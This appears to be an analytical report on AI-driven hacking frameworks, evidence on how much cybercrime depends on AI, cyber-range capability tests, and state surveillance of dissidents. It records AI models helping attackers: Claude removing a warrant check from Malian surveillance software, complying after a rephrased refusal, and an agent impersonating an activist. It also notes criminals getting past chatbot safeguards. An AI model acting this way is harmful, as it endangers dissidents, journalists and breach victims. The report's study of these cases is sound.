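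*Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) quotes Microsoft's statement that the group could "reach more than 2,250 tenants" at 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute. A tenant is one organisation's separate area within a cloud service. The FBI's alert of 13 November stated that the attack "enabled access" to those tenants. Six days later the Salina Post, a Kansas news site, published a version of the alert, *FBI warning* (2026), in which the attack led only to "attempted sign-ins". The second wording fits Microsoft's account better, so the 2,250 should not be read as a count of victims.

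Most of the sign-in traffic was also useless to the attackers. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports more than 111,000 failed attempts on 11 October, three days after the developer withdrew ARTEX. Nearly 98% of the activity hit accounts that were already locked. Microsoft acknowledged that most of the group's targeting failed, but said the group had gained lasting, privileged access at "many organizations". It did not say how many. Privileged access gives an intruder an administrator's powers, such as creating accounts and changing security settings.

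In several cases the group went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours. The FBI and many news reports repeated this figure, which the FBI appears to have taken from Microsoft. Canadian officials have since provided better support by describing equally fast incidents of their own. These are the fastest cases, though, and neither Microsoft nor the Canadian officials reported a typical time. Microsoft's account suggests that in most cases the attackers never got in.

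Microsoft connected the attack to Storm-0940 by matching internet addresses published by ConnectWise with ones from its own investigations. The security company Huntress also had data from the incident. Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* found the data consistent with Microsoft's claim that an AI agent drove the attack, but described scripted tools steered by a person. Ordinary scripts can produce thousands of sign-in attempts a minute, so speed alone would not prove that AI agents were involved.

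The evidence of AI use is stronger in a second campaign because CrowdStrike recovered the agents' records. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a China-linked group that used DeepSeek and another commercial model. The ARTEX server that controlled the attacks was sometimes open to the internet, along with the group's tools and target lists. The server targeted organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days, starting on 17 October.

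Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the group targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries on several continents, telecoms companies, and American think tanks, chipmakers and defence firms. CrowdStrike described far fewer intrusions: extensive break-ins at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, a probable one at a third, and a compromised interior ministry in the Middle East. No government or victim had publicly confirmed these findings by early November.

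Three or four ministries is still a serious result for an espionage group. A person directed the campaign, while the agents shared what they had learned and changed course when something blocked them. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) reports that in one intrusion the agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, for planning alone. That is far more than a human team could read, but it is little indication of how good the plans were.

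Security companies choose their own names for the groups they track, so Vapor Panda and Storm-0940 may overlap. Other groups certainly use ARTEX. In November Amazon described several unconnected China-linked groups. Some stole AI access keys to pay for further attacks, while another campaign used live deepfakes to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. Later that month Microsoft found prominent Chinese state-backed groups using ARTEX.

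### Do attackers still need skill?

The FBI says ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" attack many complicated targets at once. Meyers told ABC News that "you only need the intent to be successful". In the same article, Guillaume Valadon of the security company GitGuardian joked that even his grandmother, who has no laptop, could use it.

The published cases provide limited evidence that ARTEX lets unskilled people carry out attacks. Vapor Panda and Storm-0940 have both been active since 2021 and knew how to break into networks before ARTEX existed. Nobody has publicly established how skilled the South Korean attacker was. Starting an attack with ARTEX is easy, but a novice may not know which results are false, what the stolen data is worth or how to avoid arrest. Even people who can run these tools seem to make basic mistakes. Censys found 32 publicly accessible folders on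 computers running ARTEX, one of which exposed its owner's entire home directory, including a history of typed commands.

Amazon makes a narrower claim, which fits the evidence better. It says ARTEX takes over slow parts of the work, so a small group can run several intrusions at once. A moderately skilled person can therefore do more damage, even if beginners still struggle.

### Cairn and CyberStrikeAI

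ARTEX has become a common name for this class of tools, but attackers have alternatives. One is Cairn, which also takes a goal described in words and passes it to AI agents. Google found it in intrusions at American aerospace companies and judged it good at getting from a single internet address to the attacker's objective. Amazon reported in November that Chinese hackers had used Cairn while breaking into several universities in Asia, and had allegedly found a zero-day vulnerability with it.

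That allegation matters because most officials and researchers describe these tools as a faster way to do familiar things. Meyers says they have produced no new types of vulnerability. A zero-day is consistent with this, since a previously unknown flaw can be of a known type. ARTEX's best-documented attacks relied on stolen credentials and neglected systems. If Amazon is right, the most worrying result so far therefore came from the lesser-known tool.

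Less has been published about CyberStrikeAI. Google and CISA both include it among the frameworks attackers use, and Censys found it on at least 70 of the computers that were running ARTEX. Fewer had other frameworks, such as PentAGI and HexStrike AI. Some operators may have been comparing the tools or using them for different jobs. Either way, they already had a replacement if one stopped working, so removing every copy of ARTEX, even if that were possible, would still have left them with attack tools.

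### The warnings and the breaches at US agencies

Official warnings first covered one tool, then the whole class. The FBI's alert of 13 November dealt with ARTEX. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), dated 30 November and sent out the next day, named five frameworks. CISA advised organisations to take unnecessary systems off the internet, install updates promptly and use stronger login checks. The advice is standard because CISA found that the frameworks change the speed and scale of attacks, but not the methods used or the flaws exploited. Otto (2026) notes in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* that Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued similar alerts.

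On 5 December the FBI published a broader warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). An executive order directs US agencies to call AI "super intelligence", regardless of how capable it is. The FBI listed signs of an AI agent, such as very quick decisions, rapid changes to failed requests and immediate use of newly found passwords. Constantin (2026) reports in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the bureau wants organisations to cancel stolen credentials and isolate affected systems automatically, then have staff review the decision. An organisation that waits until morning for approval may act too late if an intruder needs only three hours.

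These warnings appeared during a series of US government breaches. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) lists recent disclosures from the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, along with the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the federal courts and the FBI. The Agriculture Department took several systems offline. The breach at the two intelligence agencies involved an unclassified system.

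CISA has confirmed on the record that it responded to "numerous incidents" involving agentic offensive frameworks at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. A spokesperson would not tell Greig how many federal agencies were affected, and CISA did not name any, so its statement is not evidence that AI played a part in any particular breach on Greig's list. The confirmation also doesn't cover breaches at the Pentagon, the CIA or the courts, though those may have involved AI. "Federal civilian" normally excludes the Pentagon and the CIA, and the courts are not part of the executive branch.

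Even less is publicly confirmed about who was responsible. CISA blamed no country in its advisory. The FBI named neither the agencies attacked nor the attackers, and announced no arrests (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Amazon and Google have linked particular ARTEX and Cairn campaigns to China, but the victims they described were mostly companies, universities and foreign ministries. Their findings make Chinese involvement in some of the US breaches plausible but do not prove it for the CIA, the FBI or the Agriculture Department. Anything unnamed officials tell reporters about China or AI in those cases goes beyond what the government has confirmed.

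Criminals may also be responsible for some of the attacks. News coverage suggests that Qilin, a ransomware group, attacked the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, part of the Justice Department. Widespread outages also affected Microsoft's services and several federal agencies in the weeks before the FBI's December warning, but officials blamed most of them on technical faults.

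## How much of today's hacking depends on AI?

Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of intrusions that involve AI. Many attackers use it, mostly to write and disguise code, but the evidence suggests that most ordinary cybercrime could continue without it.

"Depends on" is also a stronger claim than "involves". Someone who asks a chatbot to correct a script has used AI, but might have fixed the script anyway. To say that an attack depended on AI, an investigator would need to know what the attacker could have done without it, and no dataset records that. Researchers have several partial counts instead:

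| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An AI developer's records of banned accounts | What attackers ask a model to do | How many attackers use another model, or none |
| Caseloads of incident-response firms | Whether breaches are rising | Whether AI caused the rise |
| Complaints to the police | Losses that victims connect with AI | AI use that victims didn't notice |
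| Criminal forums | What ordinary criminals discuss and sell | What closed groups and governments do |
| Capability tests | What a model can do under set conditions | Whether anyone does it to real targets |

### The 832 accounts Anthropic banned

Guru and colleagues made the most detailed count of what attackers do with AI, using 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators identified the users. Anthropic then summarised what each user had done and matched the attack techniques to MITRE's catalogue, which produced 13,873 observations.

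Of the 832 users, 560 (67.3%) had Claude help them develop malware. The study's more prominent figure, 69%, covers a slightly wider category of attack tools. Almost as many users (64.7%) wanted help disguising files or code, and 54.9% wanted help weakening a victim's defences. Only 22.5% used Claude in the later stages, when intruders gain higher privileges and cause damage.

The two-thirds figure for writing malware with AI applies only to people who already used AI, since everyone in the sample had a Claude account. It can't be extended to hackers in general. Guru and colleagues chose the 832 accounts from a larger group that Anthropic had banned, because the company knew enough about their activities to classify them. This probably favours heavy Claude users, because someone who spread the work over several models would have left Anthropic with less evidence.

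The study also gives each account a risk score, which was 100 for GTG-1002. The score combines the threat the user poses, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential harm. Guru and colleagues add these parts instead of multiplying them, so a user who built working malware still gets a substantial score even if Anthropic knows of no victim. Scores can therefore rise without an increase in actual damage.

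The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, but they also point to a change in what users asked for. Requests related to listing the accounts on a network rose by 8.9% and requests for automated data theft by 6.2%, while the development of attack tools fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. Attackers usually list a network's accounts after they have got in, so this looks like a real shift towards using AI during intrusions, though it could partly reflect Anthropic getting better at spotting such activity.

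Guru and colleagues go further and say that the number of attackers using AI is growing, citing the rise from 33% to 56%. But those figures are shares of the sample, and the share could have risen even if the number of attackers using AI had stayed the same.

The data stop in March 2026, four months before ARTEX appeared. A similar study today would miss much of what ARTEX's users do, because most of them connect it to other companies' models.

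### The rise in breaches in October 2026

In November 2026 Reuters asked 16 incident-response, technology and insurance companies how busy they were. Most described a dramatic increase in breaches in October, and many put it between 30% and 100%, according to Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026), which carried the Reuters story. Some companies compared October with the same month in 2025 and others with the rest of 2026, so the range mixes two different measures. The individual answers varied even more:

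| Company | Change in October 2026 | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GuidePoint Security | Five times as many calls for response teams from regular customers | Not stated |
| Sygnia | Three times as many attacks | October 2025 |
| Cisco | More than twice as many incidents | Average for 2026 |
| Kroll | 72% more incidents | October 2025 |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire, Veeam | About two-thirds more incidents or critical cases | October 2025 or a similar period |
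| LevelBlue | 60% more incidents | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | 41% more incidents | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | 27% more incidents | October 2025 |
| Sophos, Huntress | No change | October 2025 |

The increase in October was real. Most of these companies saw it, even though they compete with each other and have different customers. Guy Segal, who runs the Israeli company Sygnia, said it turned away as many victims on 29 October as in the first half of the year.

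It is much harder to say how much of this was due to AI, because none of the figures separates attacks that involved AI from those that didn't. Some count requests for help, which can rise faster than breaches. A company that Sygnia turned away presumably called a competitor, so several firms could have counted the same breach. Alarming news also makes people call sooner. By then the security industry was talking about "Black October", and a customer who might have ignored a strange login in May would be more likely to report it.

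A single event can also produce many cases at once. On 21 October European governments took websites offline after researchers had used AI to find old, unnoticed flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. The attack on ConnectWise that month, in which AI also played a part, gave many organisations a reason to check their systems, whether or not the attackers had got in. Once flaws like those in PHP are public, attackers can exploit them with ordinary scripts, so some of October's extra breaches may have been due to AI even though the attackers didn't use any.

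Rapid7 gave Reuters the most useful counterevidence. Its 41% increase was part of a year-long rise that began well before ARTEX. The growth came from less serious intrusions, while the number of severe incidents stayed level. Christiaan Beek, a vice president at the company, was wary of the idea that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders. Sophos handled about as many incidents as a year earlier but billed 23% more hours, so each case seems to have taken more work. Companies that sell incident response benefit when people think attacks are surging, which makes the less dramatic answers from Rapid7, Sophos and Huntress more credible.

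Segal also said that when an American company agreed to pay a ransomware gang, the gang replied that it was "too busy currently" and would return when it had capacity. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that the gang could break into companies faster than it could collect the money.

Insurance data have the same limitation. Claims Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026) cites figures from the insurance broker Marsh showing that businesses are reporting more incidents. The rise coincided with advances in AI but may have other causes too.

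Governments have been more definite about individual attacks. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said attackers had used AI against the Department for Work and Pensions in November. Canada's government also said AI attacks had hit its digital infrastructure. These statements cover only the cases officials chose to discuss, so they don't help estimate what share of hacking depends on AI.

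### Crime complaints and criminal forums

The FBI received more than 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with reported losses of over $893 million. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures and puts American losses from all cyber-enabled crime at $16.6 billion in 2024. Losses from AI-enabled fraud would be about 5% of that previous year's total.

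That percentage is unreliable, and it covers fraud rather than hacking. Fraudsters often persuade people to hand over money without breaking into anything. The count also depends on victims suspecting AI. People can't usually tell whether a person or a model wrote a convincing email, so many cases must be missing. Other cases may be counted by mistake because the victim blamed AI for a scam that a person carried out unaided.

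Sundriyal and colleagues collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments, written between February 2018 and January 2026, from nine fraud communities on the dark web forum Dread. They searched for 32 terms connected with generative AI, such as "ChatGPT", "deepfake" and "WormGPT", the name of a chatbot marketed to criminals. Only 0.30% of these posts and comments contained any of the terms.

The rate of mentions of AI was about 20 times higher after ChatGPT's release than before, but it had been very low. The community about hacking accounted for 62% of these mentions, and even there AI came up in only 1.04% of posts and comments. The paper describes AI as saturating the communities where members exchange knowledge, which seems too strong for a rate of about 1%. AI was nearly absent where members discussed defrauding banks (three mentions) and laundering the proceeds (five).

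A keyword count can't measure use, because people can mention ChatGPT without using it for fraud, or use it every day without mentioning it. Reading the discussions gives a better idea of what people do with the technology. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) picked out 97,895 AI-related threads, started between November 2022 and December 2025, from a collection of more than 100 million posts on cybercrime forums. They analysed about 3,200 of these threads closely, and one of the three researchers read more than 20,000 further discussions.

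Hughes and colleagues found a lot of interest in AI but little sign that it had changed hacking. People who could already program used chatbots to save time on general coding, as programmers in ordinary jobs do. Beginners got little out of them because they didn't know what to ask for or how to fix the result, and they could already get ready-made attack scripts on the forums. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new vulnerability. Chatbots sold specifically to criminals disappointed most of the people who discussed them.

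AI made more difference to schemes that were already repetitive and barely profitable. Forum members used it to fill websites with text for advertising revenue, to run social media bots and to chat with the targets of romance scams. Even these schemes took a lot of manual work.

Hughes and colleagues later extended the data to 10 July 2026. From January on, large numbers of forum members began using Claude for coding, but still mostly for general programming. Many announced a finished project and then complained that they couldn't make money from it. The researchers found "no empirical evidence of major structural disruption" on the hacking side of cybercrime.

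These findings differ from the attacks by GTG-1002, and by the criminal who used Claude against 17 organisations, partly because the studies cover different people. Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anyone can join, and they acknowledge that they couldn't see invitation-only groups or larger attackers. A state espionage team has no reason to ask for advice on an open forum. The researchers argue that if AI had given criminals a big advantage, somebody would be selling tools or guides on the forums by now. For ordinary cybercrime, that was a good argument in early 2026. It became weaker when ARTEX was released in July, the month in which the data end, because criminals can download it for free instead of buying tools on a forum.

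The same study shows how easily a search for AI use can exaggerate it. Hughes and colleagues had an AI model select some of the threads they read. These were longer and more obviously relevant than the threads in their random samples, and nearly all were about coding with AI. The researchers say that reading only the selected threads would have given a "wholly misleading" picture of what people on the forums were doing. Threat reports could exaggerate AI use in a similar way.

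### What AI can do in tests

Forums and banned accounts show what people have done with AI so far. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests what AI models could do. It builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone.

One of them, The Last Ones, imitates the network of a small, weakly defended company. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from scouting to taking over the whole network, which AISI thinks would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

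The simulation was easier than a real network in several ways. The model started with access to the network, so it didn't have to find a way in from outside. There was no security team or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts. In a well-defended company, staff who notice an alert can disconnect the affected machine and cancel the stolen passwords, and the intruder may have to start again. An attack that succeeds in a simulation can therefore still fail in practice. AISI said it could not be sure that Mythos Preview would get into a well-defended system.

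It then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's authority on the subject, reviewed the design. The Last Ones had a route in that AISI had planted for the model to find. Zero Energy had none, and its security controls were stronger, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three of OpenAI's models:

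| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

This removes one of the objections to the April result, because the models can now break into a network that its builders tried to secure. The models also came up with and tested their own ideas and built tools when they needed them, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. But Zero Energy still had no security team. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a mistake in the setup also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and that AISI had switched off the safeguards that restrict what the public version will do.

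The $168 figure suggests that the cost of running the model won't stop many attackers, though it isn't the price of breaking into a real company. If only one attempt in a hundred worked against real companies, each success would cost about $16,800, while the extortionist who used Claude Code in 2025 sometimes demanded more than $500,000.

Other tests are still too hard for these models to complete. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI for security risks, uses real software and hardware in one of its tests. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite", so a perfect score on Zero Energy doesn't mean that a model can break into every system.

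The cyber capabilities of AI models have grown faster than AISI expected. In November 2025 it estimated that they were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

Criminals don't get these abilities straight away. Those who use the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra have to get past its safeguards, and forum members said that tricks for getting past the leading chatbots' safeguards usually stopped working within days. Criminals can use open-weight models instead, but in AISI's internal tests in 2025 these were six to ten months behind the leading models at cyber tasks, and a later comparison found a smaller gap. At that rate, anyone could download a model as capable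 as GPT-6.2 Astra by autumn 2027, though AISI warns that its comparison doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

### Estimating the attacks nobody sees

Apart from the tests, all this evidence depends on what people detect. An AI developer that improves its detection will ban more accounts even if misuse hasn't increased, and it will ban fewer if attackers move to open-weight models, even if they are as active as before.

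Investigators are also more likely to count an attack as AI-assisted when the attacker is careless. If the South Korean banks' attacker had closed the open folders, or the criminals in Google's zero-day case had deleted the teaching-style comments, investigators might not have recorded that AI was involved.

One person can have several accounts, and one group can run ARTEX on hundreds of computers, so neither number is a count of attackers.

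Biologists have a similar problem when they want to know how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them and release them, then catch a second batch and see how many have marks. The same calculation could in principle give an estimate of hidden cyberattacks. Here is an invented example. An AI developer finds 40 operations in a year, and a security company working independently finds 50. They compare their lists and discover that 10 operations are on both. The developer therefore found 10 of the security company's 50, or 20%. If it finds 20% of all operations, its 40 cases imply a total of 200:

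40 × 50 / 10 = 200

The two lists together contain 80 different operations, so another 120 would have escaped both companies.

The method only works if the two observers are independent, and in cybersecurity they often aren't. Suppose the two companies had been passing each other tips all year. They still find 40 and 50 operations, but now 25 are on both lists:

40 × 50 / 25 = 80

The lists now contain 65 different operations, so the estimate of how many both companies missed falls from 120 to 15, even though nothing about the attackers has changed. The companies appear to have found nearly everything because they have mostly been looking in the same places. Sharing information is useful, as in the case of Storm-2035, but it makes the estimate unreliable.

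The estimate can also be too high. An AI developer sees the people who use its own models, while a security company sees intrusions at its own customers. If those groups barely overlap, the two lists might share only four operations, and the same formula would give a total of 500. The companies could also fail to realise that they are describing the same attackers, as may have happened with Vapor Panda and Storm-0940, and each missed match raises the estimate.

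## How is AI used against political parties, dissidents and journalists?

In spring 2026, a single French-speaking activist targeted European politics. The activist, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, listed 42 targets, including parties, media outlets, think tanks and companies that supply their software, and got into the internal systems of at least 14. Anthropic estimates that the stolen databases came to between 12 and 26 gigabytes. The stolen data included details of party members and donors, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and applications from students, some of them minors.

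Anthropic did not name the political movement the activist targeted, but Loupia (2026) identified it as the French far right in *Un hacker français a utilisé Claude pour pirater des dizaines d’organisations*. The activist called the dark-web search engine "fafsearch", which supports this, because "faf" is French slang for someone on the far right.

### What one activist did with AI

For a month, the activist ran the campaign on AI access stolen from paying customers. Companies that build products on a model like Claude get an API key, a code that lets their software use the model and bills their account. Some accidentally publish these keys inside their software. The activist wrote a program to find them and switched from one stolen key to another, so the requests blended in with the customers' own.

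AI agents scouted the targets, reviewed code and checked findings from different AI models. Claude helped the activist develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, software that many websites run on, and set up a system to test it. The attack worked on at least four sites and gave the activist an administrator's account without a valid password. The activist copied the 140,000 records from the campaign-management platform by having agents repeatedly query an exposed search function.

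The activist also targeted journalists. A script hidden in one media outlet's website collected technical details about thousands of visitors' browsers, while the activist looked for the editorial staff's login sessions.

Fafsearch combined the stolen files with tens of millions of rows from older leaks, including national health identifiers and data from breaches of the justice system. Leaks like these come in different formats, so the activist used AI to help convert the phone and identity numbers to a common form so that a search could find the same person in all of them. A party's membership list reveals only who belongs to it, but a hostile stranger who combines it with an older leak may also learn how to reach those people.

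AI mainly increased how much one person could do. A skilled programmer could have learned to do any of these jobs, but doing all of them against 42 targets in one spring would probably have taken a team. The search engine was not a new idea. *Un moteur de recherche pirate permet de retrouver les données volées* (Loupia, 2026) described another one that could find the phone number of Marine Le Pen or Jean-Luc Mélenchon, two of France's best-known politicians, from just a name.

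Anthropic's claim that the activist worked alone is less certain. Paquette (2026), in *Comment un hacker a constitué un gigantesque fichier de sympathisants d’extrême droite*, investigated what appears to be the same case and left open whether one hacker or a team was responsible. He also reported the use of at least one Chinese AI model besides Claude, so Anthropic probably saw only part of the work. The targets he lists include subscribers to the far-right magazine Frontières. Rahmoune (2026), in *Fuites chez Frontières*, reported that security flaws at the magazine had put the data of tens of thousands of subscribers at risk.

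Earlier that year, France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI (2026), had said it knew of no attacks on French targets that used AI. In November, the far-right party Rassemblement National admitted that a cyberattack had exposed its members' data, according to Clubic's *Le Rassemblement national avoue avoir subi une cyberattaque* (2026). Later breaches like this one aren't necessarily part of this campaign and may not have involved AI.

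### China's "cyber special operations"

The Chinese police have hundreds of people to harass dissidents, so they need AI less to do a team's work. In February 2026, OpenAI described a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who was documenting "cyber special operations", the user's term for covert campaigns against critics of the Communist Party in China and abroad.

In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia and soon became prime minister. The user wanted to spread negative comments about her, accuse her of far-right leanings and stir up anger over the cost of living and American tariffs. The plan also included posing as foreign residents to email Japanese politicians complaints about her stance on immigration, and posting favourable comments about life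 in Inner Mongolia.

ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on a campaign with the same themes, apart from Inner Mongolia. The operators had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI found the campaign's hashtag, which means "right-wing symbiont", on several platforms, along with cartoons of Takaichi. Some were labelled "AI-generated" but did not appear to come from OpenAI's models.

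The refusal therefore didn't prevent the campaign, but hardly anyone saw the posts OpenAI found. Of these, the most popular cartoon on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views. The user acknowledged in the report that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

ChatGPT did help edit the user's status reports, which gave OpenAI a detailed description of how the police work. The reports referred to more than 100 tactics, many of which rely more on people than on AI. For example, operators claimed to have tried to silence a dissident called Hui Bo on X by posting abusive replies, provoking him into arguing back and then filing thousands of complaints about his answers. They also said they had created dozens of fake copies of his account. In November 2025 OpenAI found that X had restricted the real account and that a search for his name brought up the fakes. This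 fits the operators' claims but doesn't prove that the complaints caused the restriction.

Some of the intimidation took place offline. According to the user, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, photographed the posters and circulated the pictures as if the posters were authentic. Operators also posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that the dissident's public statements had broken the law.

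A police employee has reason to exaggerate in a report on the unit's achievements. OpenAI could not confirm many of the claims but found outside support for some. The user described spreading a false report that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, with an obituary and photos of a gravestone. The Chinese service of Voice of America, a US government broadcaster, had reported on such a hoax in 2023. That year the US Justice Department also accused Chinese officers of using fake accounts to threaten dissidents in the United States and of breaking into their livestreams.

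AI had a supporting role in this. In the reports, the user mentioned AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, and claimed that teams in one province had tried DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese open-weight models. Some of the false complaints to platforms included AI-generated screenshots as evidence. The same province had about 300 people working on influence operations, so AI had not replaced human workers there.

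### Finding and sorting dissidents

Before the police can harass a dissident, they have to know who the dissident is and what might frighten or tempt them. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes several systems built for this purpose:

| Operator | People of interest | What Claude did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probably a contractor for Chinese state security | Uyghurs in Syria | Profiled possible informants and wrote messages to recruit them |
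| A China-based religious affairs operation | Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures | Compiled dossiers, including scandals and other possible leverage |
| Users linked to Chinese police and state security | People with grievances against officials, and activists abroad | Wrote daily reports and looked up the routes and venues of protests |
| Two Iranian security units | Iranians at home and opposition accounts abroad | Built tools to identify users and analysed 155,216 tweets |
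| S2T, a commercial intelligence company | Social media users in Iran and the Gulf | Sorted people by location, social group and political leaning |
| A consultant for Mali's intelligence service | Users of about 25 million SIM cards | Helped write the surveillance software |

The Syrian operation depended heavily on AI because the operator spoke no Arabic. The operator collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and had Claude look for people with money troubles, doubts about their cause or relatives still in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China. Claude then drafted messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they arrived and acted as an Arabic-speaking expert to check whether the deception was convincing. The operator offered to pay some of these people for information about Uyghur units in the Syrian army. The operator also planned to use bots and mass complaints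 against Uyghur journalists abroad, particularly those at the Uyghur Post.

One of the Iranian units used Claude to build a Firefox extension that looked like a tool for checking prayer times but collected the identities of social media users. The other unit analyzed tweets and produced a list of 39 opposition accounts. Both units fed data into a shared system in which each person's file had fields for beliefs, criminal record, social media accounts and "action".

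In Mali the consultant used Claude to program a system that analysed people's data with models on the government's own computers. The system could recognise a voice across different SIM cards and flag people who used encryption. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant check from the part that writes a dossier on any phone number. A journalist's call records can reveal confidential sources. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting journalists and opposition figures.

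Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) concludes from these cases that it is getting easier for governments to spy on dissidents and journalists. The Malian system is the strongest evidence, because one consultant built most of it with AI. The software kept running after Anthropic banned the consultant's account.

The evidence for these surveillance cases comes mainly from Anthropic's own records, with some outside support. In 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories used a leaked company brochure to describe an S2T surveillance product whose features closely match what Anthropic saw. Anthropic caught S2T's newer project at the pilot stage and found no sign that the later steps, such as hacking people's devices, had reached real targets. The Chinese cases share a target, Teacher Li, a Chinese dissident who republishes censored news and protest footage on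 X. Police-linked users of Claude monitored his account, and OpenAI's user described efforts to harass him. He appears in both companies' separate records, but this doesn't show that the same officers were involved.

Claude refused some of the work, including covert interrogation in the Syrian operation. In another case, it refused to produce a weekly report for the Chinese police but complied when the user rephrased the request. It then produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which included close monitoring and coercive questioning. Claude refused the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling but complied with many requests for the software that made profiling possible.

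Anthropic can sometimes see the work of operators who use Chinese models. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes Anthropic's finding that two Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, had secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude. One request contained surveillance footage of a person being tracked by someone probably connected to the Chinese military.

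AI can also wrongly label people as opponents of the government. S2T's system estimated people's political leanings from social media posts and attached a confidence rating to each estimate. If such a system is wrong about someone, that person may be questioned or arrested, a more serious consequence than the time GTG-1002's hackers lost when Claude gave them a false password.

### Harm without a large audience

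An exile network impersonated an Iranian activist to the activist's own contacts. There was no sign that the Iranian government was involved. Anthropic linked the network to the People's Mojahedin Organization (MEK), an opposition group, and its political wing. At least four people in the network worked for the political wing's media outlets, but Anthropic could not establish how much control its leaders had over the network.

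The network cloned the activist's personal Telegram account. It had Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to copy his style, then told the AI agent in Persian that it was now the activist. The agent held live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, were unaware that AI was involved. The network analysed almost 52,000 messages from these conversations and built psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. It also used the impersonation accounts to send a made-up news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

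Anthropic put the operation at only level two on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads. The scale is a poor guide to harm here because a private conversation may never spread. The contacts shared their views with someone they thought they knew, and the network was also sorting Iranians by city, occupation and arrest history. Iran treats the MEK as a terrorist organisation. If the authorities obtained the network's files, people could be punished for contact with a group they didn't know they were talking to.

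The Chinese operations also look unsuccessful if judged only by their audience. The user recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, but fewer than 150 got more than 300 shares or comments. However, the user also claimed that harassment had led some dissidents to post less or give up entirely. OpenAI couldn't confirm this, though it thought the claims "should not be taken lightly". Hui Bo and Teacher Li were still active at the end of November 2025, so the harassment doesn't always work. The people it has silenced are harder to count, because it is difficult to tell whether someone stopped posting out of fear or lost interest.

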